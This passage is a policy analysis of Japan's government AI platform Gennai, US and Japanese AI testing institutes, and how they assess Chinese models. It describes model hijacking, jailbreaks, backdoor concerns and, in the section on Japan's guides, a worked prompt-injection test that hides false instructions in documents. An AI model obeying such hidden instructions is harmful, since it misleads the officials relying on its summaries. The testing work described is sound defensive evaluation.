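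The models in the trial suggest that a foreign base is acceptable. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* announces tests of models from five Japanese companies. It names three: NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime. Fujitsu and the Canadian company Cohere originally developed Takane from Cohere's Command R+ model. But a Canadian base may raise fewer objections than a Chinese one.

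#### Would the tests detect a Chinese slant?

Applicants had to test their models on 50 questions that the Digital Agency revealed only during the test. Some questions contained traps, such as a request to explain a 2018 treaty that doesn't exist. Others asked about Japanese law, grammar and logic. One of the eight kinds of question covered Japan's history, values and official government positions, so a model that called the Senkaku Islands Chinese could have failed that part.

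It could also have passed by luck. If the 50 questions were spread evenly, about six were of this kind. A model that departs from the official position on one such question in ten has a 53% chance (0.9^6) of answering all six acceptably. Each company received different questions, which makes it harder to prepare answers but also to compare the results.

In the next round of tests, planned for September to November 2026, the agency would show officials answers from different models without naming the models and ask which answer they preferred. This should show which model people like working with, but it is a poor way to detect a slant, because an official may well prefer a fluent answer that leaves out the Japanese position.

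A policy document from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) describes a more suitable comparison. In the fiscal year ending March 2027, the Digital Agency is due to use several models in Gennai and check, among other things, whether they favor particular values. The government will then set criteria for choosing models. For the following year, it plans a system that can pick a Japanese or foreign model for each task and switch if a supplier fails or withdraws.

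The ministry calls the aim "AI sovereignty", meaning that Japan can make its own decisions, replace a model and keep working if someone cuts it off. This aim can count against American models as well as Chinese ones. An American company can withdraw a hosted model from Japan, but neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can withdraw a copy of Qwen that is already on a server in Tokyo. Downloaded Chinese weights are therefore safer from a cutoff than a closed American model, although the ministry might not get the next version.

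#### Agents

The choice of model matters more now that Gennai can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Digital Agency began giving ministries an agent tool on October 20, 2026, and published safety rules called the Gennai standard the same day. The agency plans to add, by about December, a workshop where officials can build their own agents.

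The American order against DeepSeek appeared in the Federal Register on the same day, but this seems to be a coincidence, since Japan's Digital Agency had already listed AI agents among its plans in March. In *デジタル庁「源内」にAIエージェント機能、政府職員約18万人へ順次展開 ソブリンAIが国家・経済安全保障で重要になる理由*, 三村 (2026) connects the launch with Japan's reliance on overseas services in general and its control over its own data.

For platforms on which officials can build agents, the board's guideline already requires the ministry either to restrict agents that act without a person judging their output or to have officials report them before first use. This is a sensible precaution against hijacking, because a person who has to approve an agent's message can stop it. The rule applies equally to agents that run on Gemini and those that run on a Chinese model.

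### Were Chinese models to blame for the data leaks?

In October 2026, after a series of data leaks in Japan, the broadcaster TV Kochi quoted Nakamoto, the head of the security firm VLC Security Lab, as saying in an interview that language models from Chinese companies carry out dangerous instructions. Many online commenters took this as proof that Chinese models are dangerous, while others objected that a model's nationality was irrelevant.

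Nakamoto then clarified the statement in an interview with 村田 (2026), *「どの国のモデルか」は本質ではない 「中国製LLMは危険な指示を実行」発言で話題の専門家に補足してもらった*. Nakamoto explained that it did not apply to all Chinese models, because safeguards differ greatly between developers, models and even versions. People can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and attackers have also misused American models by jailbreaking them. Nakamoto still considered Chinese models' protections against hacking looser than those of North American models.

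The interview that started the argument contained no evidence that Chinese models had caused the Japanese leaks. Nakamoto's firm had not confirmed that anyone used a Chinese model in them. Nakamoto had mentioned the attack on South Korean financial institutions only as an example of how AI makes hacking more efficient, and did not mean to blame the rise in leaks on any particular model.

Nakamoto concluded that the essential problem is that attackers can freely use AI with weak safeguards or none, whichever country's model they use. This is convincing as a point about attackers, and it fits the American test results, in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, refused most openly malicious hacking requests. It also means that procurement rules can't do much about such attacks, since attackers aren't bound by them.

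The argument doesn't apply when a ministry chooses a hosted service, because the country still affects who can demand the data.

村田 reports that Nakamoto advised companies and the public to manage passwords carefully, use multi-factor authentication, fix known flaws quickly and monitor logs. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses.

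## Has the US testing center moved from AI safety to assessing rival models?

The center, CAISI, has partly shifted to assessing rival models. The government has told it to assess "adversary" AI since 2025, and every evaluation it has published since then has been of a Chinese model. But CAISI seems to test American models more often than Chinese ones, without publishing the results. Its reports have moved back toward ordinary safety questions, with more about hacking and less about prices and propaganda.

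### What the government has told the center to do

In his 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, President Biden declared that AI "must be safe and secure" and that this would require standardized evaluations. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute that November. In the department's announcement about the institute's leaders, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the work as developing guidelines for safety and security, engaging with civil society and business, and cooperating closely with allies.

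The institute also did national-security work before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 it set up and chaired TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group that was to test AI models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The group included members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. The institute's interest in one country's models was new in 2025.

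Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, removed "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had passed for national security for too long. But in the same statement he promised that commercial AI would remain "secure to our national security standards".

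A month later, Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, particularly for censorship and the Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results. The center's home page at NIST now lists six tasks, three of which go beyond what the institute did in 2024.

| Task | Similar to the institute's work in 2024? |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Yes |
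| Make agreements with developers and test for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes |
| Work with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Yes |
| Compare US and adversary systems, and track foreign adoption and international competition | No |
| Look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems | No |
| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation of US technology and seek US dominance of international standards | No |

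The government added assessing rival models to the center's job without removing the older tasks. The list does not include the word "safety", but a test of whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon is the same whether or not it is called a safety test.

A March 2026 presentation gives a stronger impression of change. In it, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. Two concern wider use of AI in the American economy and of American AI abroad. The other three are tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. CAISI also tests American models for dangerous abilities, but the list doesn't include that work. However, the list is weak evidence of how the staff spend their time.

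The center's latest name gives almost no information about its purpose. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs all departments and agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The center published its GLM-5.3 report as CAISI on September 17 and was called CAISSI by late October. Its tasks are nearly the same as those NIST described in September 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

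### Who tests the most powerful American models?

On June 2, 2026, Trump gave an important part of this work to other agencies. The text of his executive order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified benchmarks for the hacking ability of AI models. They have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director.
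2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Trump names several officials whom the director must consult on this, and none of them is from NIST.
3. Developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare.

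Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. It mentions neither CAISI nor China.

Much of the process is secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but not published it, although the order classifies only the benchmarks and the threshold. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

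A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those officials. CAISI could continue testing internally. Some officials thought Trump had assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

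Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he asked Cairncross and the White House science director to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. One reason he gave was that its findings on DeepSeek help American businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks later, followed by reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. So if the pause covered Chinese models at all, it ended within about six weeks. Since June, CAISI has published three reports on Chinese models and some general guidance, but no reports on an American model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, is therefore too broad in stating that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

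The difference may have an innocent explanation. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, so CAISI reveals little by publishing its scores. A report on an unreleased American model could expose trade secrets or alert hackers to a flaw before the company fixes it. But these concerns are much weaker once the model is on sale, and in 2024 the institute published results for American models at about the time the companies released them.

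### How many Chinese and American models has the center tested?

The published evaluations of particular models, going by NIST's list of the center's work and the institute's 2024 announcements, divide as follows:

| Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, as the AI Safety Institute | None | 2 reports, both with Britain's institute |
| June 2025 to May 2026 | 3 reports | None |
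| June to December 2026 | 3 reports, one with Britain's institute | None |

The 2024 reports covered Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These publications alone would suggest that the center switched completely from American to Chinese models.

CAISI's published reports don't reflect most of its testing. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. By then it had published three reports covering five Chinese models. Even if each model counted as a separate evaluation, that leaves more than 35 others. Some may have been of Chinese models that CAISI never reported on, or of the American models it used for comparison. But CAISI has had testing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration, so most of the others were probably of American models.

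CAISI also gained more American models to test that month by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a "sharp change" from putting rapid innovation first. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that they cover tests before and after release, and that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. The Commerce Department then removed the section about the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden.

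CAISI's published reports on Chinese models also contain a good deal about American ones, because it runs both on the same tests. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, shows that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was much better at building attacks than the Chinese model. But CAISI has not published a separate report on how well American developers' safeguards hold up.

#### The reviews of June 2026

The US government's toughest action on AI models in 2026 targeted American ones. In June it restricted foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. On June 26 the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said it would limit GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. Japan Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* calls this level of government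 scrutiny unprecedented.

For about two weeks, an American bank could run DeepSeek's V4 Pro but could not use Mythos 5. The US government was worried enough about the hacking ability of a leading American model to interfere with its sale, which suggests that its concerns still extend beyond rivals' models.

But CAISI had little to do with these decisions. Transformer reports that Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, was briefed on the Anthropic model's abilities, and that his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but the outcome depended on a struggle between people close to Trump, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, yet Amazon went to him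 with its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models.

### Does the center measure safety or competition?

The center's 2025 evaluations covered both safety and competition, but it has since dropped most of the measures that serve competition. Any AI safety institute might test whether a model can hack, whether it helps people make weapons, and whether attackers can hijack it or get past its safeguards. The first DeepSeek evaluation also covered three things that have less to do with safety: what the model costs, how many people have adopted it, and how often it repeats the Chinese government's claims.

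| Report | Cost | Adoption | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No | No | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | No | No | No |

This division is somewhat inexact, because measures of competitiveness can also inform safety work. Britain's institute also calculates the cost of a hacking task, because more criminals can afford a cheap attack. Adoption figures help show how many people a flaw might affect. The number of months by which a Chinese model trails is useful for safety too. If open-weight models are four months behind in hacking, defenders have about four months after the release of a dangerous closed model before anyone can download an equally capable one.

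The test for state narratives is the clearest case of a measure aimed at a rival, since it covered only the Chinese Communist Party's claims. CAISI left the test out of its last four reports, even though Trump had asked for work on this subject in his Action Plan. If CAISI's main purpose were to discredit Chinese AI, it would have been more likely to keep the test, which produced some of its most quotable results.

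It would also have been less likely to publish findings that don't help American companies sell their models. CAISI reported, for example, that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests, and that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2.

Much of the center's other work applies to models from any country. In November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. If 20 of 100 untrained people succeed at a laboratory task using only a search engine, and 26 of another 100 succeed with the model's help, the uplift is 6 percentage points. With groups that small, the difference could easily be chance, which is one reason evaluators need guidance. The center has also published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI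 models.

Outside companies also contribute to this work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI meant to help government agencies judge a model's chemistry-related risks. Agencies could use it on Chinese or American models.

#### What Lutnick said and what the center found

The case for calling CAISI a political body rests more on Lutnick's statement about the first DeepSeek evaluation than on the tests. He said the report was clear that "American AI dominates", and NIST printed his statement above the findings in its announcement.

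NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models "lag behind" and that the best American model did better on "almost every benchmark", by a wide margin in software and hacking. It said the security problems and censorship "may pose a risk". Lutnick went further and warned that relying on "foreign AI" in general is dangerous. DeepSeek was the only foreign developer whose models CAISI had tested, so its results are not evidence about a French model from Mistral or a Japanese one.

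Lutnick also left out the finding that the use of Chinese models had grown quickly. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000%, which suggests that American AI did not dominate in every way that mattered to customers. None of this makes CAISI's scores wrong, but a foreign government reading the announcement would have read Lutnick's conclusion before the evidence.

### Who uses the results?

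Supporters of tougher policy on China use the public reports to make their case. Budd cited two of them in his letter. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also cites them and repeats the 12-to-1 hijacking figure without mentioning that the American average excluded gpt-oss.

It is harder to find a decision that CAISI's work changed. Homeland Security's published reasons for banning DeepSeek, for example, don't include CAISI's tests. The White House could have drawn on CAISI's knowledge of Mythos in June 2026 but apparently made little use of it. Being called a national-security assessor implies some influence over national-security decisions, but CAISI has had very little publicly visible influence on decisions about Chinese or American models.

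American developers are probably the main users of the unpublished results, because they can fix a flaw before release. CAISI helped OpenAI do this in 2025 by finding a way to take over ChatGPT Agent. But Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by Britain's institute and none by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies didn't publish, or it may have found fewer.

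Federal buyers may become another group of users. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate models for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI. This would be a fairly ordinary job for a standards agency, and most of the models would presumably be American.

The center may also be moving closer to the White House. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to an office there, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October Trump put Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. If Clayton's group relies on CAISI's tests, the center will have the kind of user it has lacked so far. But Clayton could just as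 easily rely on the NSA, which is already responsible for deciding which models the June order covers.

### Should a safety body test a rival's models?

The best argument for testing Chinese models is that the government needs to know what they can do. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, told Congress in 2025 that DeepSeek had caught the government unprepared. Officials issued the first bans on R1 about eight months before CAISI published any test results, which supports his claim.

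CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a national-security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. In June 2026 it complained that the department had published only three, all weeks or months late. CAISI has become faster since then but still misses the 72-hour target. It took 31 days to report on GLM-5.2 and 34 to report on GLM-5.3. Its quickest report, on Kimi K3, took seven days, but it covered only hacking and CAISI had help from Britain's institute.

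A full evaluation in three days is probably unrealistic for a small center. Adaptive attacks like those CAISI used on GLM-5.2 take time to run, and staff then have to check the logs for cheating and faulty installations. A short warning about hacking ability might be possible if CAISI had the tests ready and got the model on the day of its release. CNAS says some of the delay came after the technical analysis was complete. If so, officials could save time by approving reports faster, without rushing the tests.

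CNAS also proposes that evaluators concentrate on what Chinese models can do rather than on how far they trail American ones, which would bring CAISI closer to a traditional safety institute. A model that can break into a hospital's network endangers the hospital whether or not an American model could do it faster. Reports focused on capabilities in this way would leave much less room for claims that American AI dominates.

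The think tank also argues that researchers and regulators have focused on American developers and given Chinese ones "a free pass". The complaint was reasonable in June 2026, when the government was holding back American models while anyone could download V4 Pro. But it doesn't describe CAISI's publications well, since by then the center had published three reports on Chinese models and none on American ones in a year.

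#### Could it cost the center its safety work?

Critics' fears have changed since DeepSeek's release. In February 2025 they expected budget cuts to destroy the institute. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that closing it would not make American companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the cuts would damage AI safety research, in a passage Fortune headed "A gift to China". Even the institute's defenders were already citing rivalry with China as a reason to keep it.

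Assessing Chinese models may have helped the institute survive by giving an administration hostile to regulation a reason to keep the staff. This plausibly explains why Lutnick renamed the institute instead of closing it, although he gave a different explanation.

The more serious danger now is that CAISI is too small and unstable for all its tasks. It receives $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer estimates that CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan, and that Britain's institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. Fall replaced him and resigned after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily in charge, according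 to SC Media.

Because CAISI has so few people, spending a month on GLM-5.2 takes some of them away from work on American models. No public record shows how CAISI divides its time, so outsiders can't tell how much safety work it has given up. The 40 evaluations suggest that it hasn't abandoned American models. Its frequent changes of leadership have probably done more harm than evaluating Chinese models has.

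The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that the administration's cuts to agencies, contradictory views on regulation and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. Giving the most sensitive tests to the NSA might supply the missing hacking expertise, but it makes that oversight harder to trust, because outsiders can't check a classified benchmark.

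#### Could it cost the center its credibility?

Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to Trump could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, leaving the center better funded but less independent.

There is little sign that anyone has altered the results for Chinese models. CAISI published findings that favored them, and British researchers reached broadly similar conclusions about how far behind they were. But even if each report is accurate, CAISI's choice of what to publish can still mislead a buyer in a country such as Indonesia, because the American government tests its rivals' models in public and its own companies' models in private. Since June 2025, CAISI's publications about particular models have included six reports on the weaknesses of Chinese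 models and none devoted to an American one.

CAISI could answer much of this criticism by publishing a short report on each American model after its release, leaving out any dangerous details. The institute did roughly that in 2024. OpenAI, whose models these reports would cover, has asked for the center to have more money and support, though it may not want its own models' faults made public.

Some members of Congress want to protect the center by writing its role into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do this and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST and have it license independent auditors of AI models. Neither had become law when Transformer described them in July.

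The first bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST. Some legislators have considered moving it to another department, such as Energy, State or War (the Defense Department's new name), because the Commerce Department's main purpose, economic growth, can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets. A move to the War Department would remove the commercial conflict but make it much harder to persuade other countries that CAISI's reports on Chinese models are neutral.

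## Does Japan's AI Safety Institute assess Chinese models for national security?

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has only begun to assess Chinese models for national security. Until the spring of 2026, it mainly produced guides and tools that companies could use to test their own AI. Later that year it measured how well one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could write attack code. The government now wants the institute to evaluate powerful models in order to prevent threats to national security, but its plans do not single out China.

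| | Up to March 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Methods and standards for AI safety | Government papers add the prevention of threats to national security |
| Chinese models tested | None named in its annual report | GLM-5.3 |
| What it measures | Whatever a company chooses to check with its guides | Ability to write attack code |
| Who uses the results | Mostly companies | Companies, with plans to inform the security agencies |

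### From AI safety to national security

In its annual report of March 31, 2026, AISI says its purpose is to study and promote ways to evaluate AI safety. (The English version is J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).) Its definition of AI safety covers harm to people, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Security here means protecting an AI system from its own weaknesses and from outside attacks, not protecting Japan from a foreign power. The report discusses national security only in passing, noting that the American work has widened to include it.

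A week later, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) presented a plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). On its last slide, officials wrote that the institute does not examine models for national security or cybersecurity. It doesn't test whether a model malfunctions deliberately, steers people's thinking or contains backdoors, which are close to the main fears about Chinese model weights.

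The same plan gives the institute three missions. The first two are to spread trustworthy AI products and to make Japanese industry more competitive through international standards. The third is to help prevent events that threaten national security, including harm to people's lives and property from the spread of AI. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, included this third mission in J-AISI slides dated May 21.

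The government went further mid-year in a draft of its second national AI plan, 内閣府's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, proposing that the institute "actively" evaluate high-performance AI for the same purpose. Under a cybersecurity program called Project YATA-Shield, the institute is also supposed to test models' hacking ability and collect information on it.

Neither paper names a Chinese model. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported in June that the government had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when it described the growing risk of cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office plan's example of a Chinese threat also involves an American model. The plan describes a September 2025 attack in which a group backed by the Chinese government used Anthropic's Claude Code to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic, humans did only 10% to 20% of the work.

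The institute's legal position has changed less than its missions. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry, and the Digital Agency shares responsibility for it. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party wants the Cabinet Office to become a supervising ministry too, because that office coordinates AI policy. This would require a change in the law, which the Cabinet Office was still studying in April.

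### What the guides ask an evaluator to do

One of the institute's two best-known guides sets out what to check in an AI system. The other explains *red teaming*, in which testers look for weaknesses by acting as attackers. The institute revised both in March 2025, adding detailed procedures and reports to the second guide after trying out red teaming on a prototype system.

The first guide lists things to check but leaves evaluators to design the tests. For example, suppose the company in Osaka wants to check the security of Minato, the invented summarizing tool built on Alibaba's Qwen, before selling it to the transport ministry.

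1. It picks a weakness that matters for this product. Minato reads documents from outside the ministry, so the company chooses hidden instructions.
2. It turns that worry into a question it can answer by counting: how often does Minato obey an instruction hidden in a document?
3. It prepares the data. It might take 50 documents on port fees and hide a line in each that tells the tool to report a fee as abolished.
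4. It runs Minato on all 50. If six summaries report the false change, the failure rate is 12%.
5. Its red team then rewrites the instructions that failed, to see whether a more determined attacker would do better.
6. The company fixes what it can and repeats the test.

This work is useful and addresses the same weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models. But the company decides what to test and how many failures to accept, and it can keep the results private. The company might find that Minato is easy to hijack without learning whether the problem came from Qwen or from its own training. It would also be unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by chance.

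The third and fourth steps take expertise that many companies lack, so the institute released a free testing tool in September 2025, with sample data and source code that anyone can adapt. About ten companies then joined a task force to improve it. Their conclusions appear in J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026). The harms it lists include negative effects on users and society, and damage to the reputations of AI developers and providers. Companies naturally worry about their reputations, but this has little to do with assessing a rival country's technology.

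Most of the institute's other publications also serve businesses, including advice on data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. One exception is a survey of known attacks on AI systems, which a security agency could also use.

### Tests with other countries

The institute also takes part in tests with its counterparts abroad, through a network that first met in November 2024. According to the Cabinet Office, Japan leads the network's work on joint testing. In July 2025, the members published reports on their second and third exercises. The second exercise was about how to evaluate models in different languages.

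These exercises are mainly meant to improve the tests. If two institutes run the same model and get different scores, they can learn whether a translation, a grader or a setting caused the difference. A ministry choosing a model would learn less from them, because they aren't designed to rank products. The network has since replaced "safety institutes" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation science", which describe this work better.

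Outside the network, the Japanese and South Korean institutes also held their first joint technical workshop on October 8 and 9, 2026, with 30 participants. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Korean side presented its red teaming of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

### The result on GLM-5.3

Neither the annual report nor J-AISI's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, an official list of its activities in the year to March 2026, includes a result for a named Chinese model. The institute therefore published no such result for DeepSeek while Japanese ministries were deciding whether to use it.

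The institute later found that GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese model, was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code. This is a real change from March, less than nine months earlier, when the institute still counted such testing among its future tasks.

The result agrees with Z.ai's own account, and confirmation from a public body with nothing to sell is helpful. But defenders can't judge how dangerous a model is from a ratio. A model that goes from completing 2% of tasks to 5% has more than doubled its score, as has one that goes from 40% to 85%, but only the second completes most of them.

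The finding also covers only one of the concerns about Chinese models. It doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 contains a backdoor or what the model writes about the Senkaku Islands. The institute's work on GLM-5.3 counts as a security assessment of a Chinese model, but the test would have been just as appropriate for an American one, so it isn't evidence that the institute looks for threats specific to China.

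### Why was there no test of DeepSeek in 2025?

A test of how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's R1 would have fitted the institute's remit. Its definition of AI safety includes security, and the government's 2024 innovation strategy made it the central institution for AI safety in Japan (J-AISI, 2025). The National Security Secretariat, the police and the defense ministry are among the bodies that oversee its work.

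The institute works on instructions from the Cabinet Office and the ministries. In February 2025, the government treated DeepSeek mostly as a matter of personal data and procurement, and assigned those issues to the privacy regulator and the offices for cybersecurity and digital policy. If no ministry asked the institute to test the model's weights, it had little reason to make that a priority.

The Cabinet Office blames the institute's lack of national-security analysis on a shortage of money and people. Its earlier paper, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, gives this shortage as the reason the institute produced only guides for companies, and lists the missing national-security analysis separately, without explaining it. The April version gives the shortage as the background to both.

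Japan's institute was short of staff, money and equipment. The Cabinet Office reported that the institute had 31 staff, including people who also worked for IPA or the research institute RIKEN, and an extra budget of 380 million yen for fiscal 2024. It put the American center's budget for the same year at $10 million (about 1.5 billion yen), roughly four times as much. The Japanese institute also lacked the dedicated computers and test systems that its foreign counterparts had.

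Staff numbers explain less than they seem to. The Cabinet Office estimated that the American center had about 30 people in 2024, while AISI puts the figure at about 60. Even if the higher figure is right, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models with only about twice as many people as AISI has. CAISI probably benefited from better equipment and access to tests that other agencies had helped build.

Japan could also have asked DeepSeek's models a list of questions about Japanese history and territory, as CAISI did about China. Asking them would have cost very little, and a small team of specialists could have checked the answers in a few weeks. A shortage of computers can explain why Japan didn't repeat CAISI's hacking tests, but not why it didn't ask these questions.

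The institute may also have had trouble handling secrets. It calls itself a "virtual organization" and says it is hard to respond quickly because its members follow different rules on managing information. These differences matter more for a report on a suspected backdoor than for a public guide, because the report may have to stay secret until ministries have removed the product, and a part-time researcher from another organization might not be allowed to see it. The Cabinet Office now plans to use Japan's security clearance system for the institute's work.

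Officials may also have preferred not to rank countries' models. The Cabinet Office doesn't give this as a reason, but it would fit the government's habit of writing rules that don't name China. During the consultations on strengthening the institute, one participant was concerned that Japan had no forum for deciding how to position itself internationally. Publishing a harsh result on DeepSeek would have been partly a foreign-policy decision, and it may not have been clear who could make it.

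The GLM-5.3 result shows that Japan has no firm rule against publishing findings on Chinese models. Limited capacity and the lack of a request therefore seem the most likely reasons for the silence on DeepSeek. Diplomatic caution may have contributed, particularly on political slant, where a test would have needed few resources but the result would have been sensitive.

### More staff and more money

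On December 19, 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to expand Japan's AI Safety Institute, aiming for a staff of 200, about the size of the British institute, and to leave nothing undone on AI security. The ruling party proposed the same day that the institute grow to 60 people first. The party also wanted foreign developers to commission the institute to test frontier models before release.

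The Cabinet Office plans to expand the institute more slowly than Takaichi's target suggests. It expects 60 people in the fiscal year ending March 2027 and 100 two years later, and its timetable gives no date for reaching 200. To speed up hiring, IPA was to adjust its pay rules to let the institute offer higher and more flexible salaries, since ordinary public-sector pay deters many AI specialists.

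Ministries were also asked to lend the institute 13 people for a year or two:

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Guidelines, data quality and certification in areas such as health care, robotics and finance | 5 |
| Running the organization | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how people use AI, including improper use | 1 |

National security is therefore a small part of the expansion. Even if these three officials worked only on Chinese models, they could hardly replicate CAISI's program, though they could ask colleagues for tests and pass on the results.

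The institute's funding grew much faster than its staff. The government set aside 8.8 billion yen for it in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, 23 times the previous year's amount. That is about $59 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used, almost six times CAISI's annual budget. But it was a one-time sum, and the institute has to divide it among Japanese-language tests, AI agents, research on robots that work beside people, and preparations for testing frontier models. In April the Cabinet Office was still looking for stable funding for later years.

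The Cabinet Office wants the institute to use its new test systems to check whether people could misuse frontier models to cause serious harm, such as by making chemical or biological weapons. It expects to start with new products from companies that have signed cooperation agreements. Anthropic signed one in October 2025, so American models may be tested first. The institute could test a Chinese open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 without an agreement.

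The plan also includes evaluating "AI of international concern", with the aim of leading other countries' responses. Officials don't define the phrase. It could apply equally to Mythos or to a Chinese model with a suspected backdoor.

#### Who would receive the results?

So far, companies have been the main users of the institute's work. More than 30 organizations take part in its projects on robotics, health care, data quality and certification. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to share information about AI incidents with the cybersecurity office, the National Security Secretariat, the defense ministry and the economy ministry.

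Some of these bodies are already following the institute's expansion closely. The Cabinet Office's record of the April meeting lists officials from the cybersecurity office, the national police's security bureau, and the defense ministry's cyber division. The economy ministry sent the head of an office that works to stop technology from leaking abroad. But they were there to discuss a plan, and their attendance doesn't show that any of them had used a test result.

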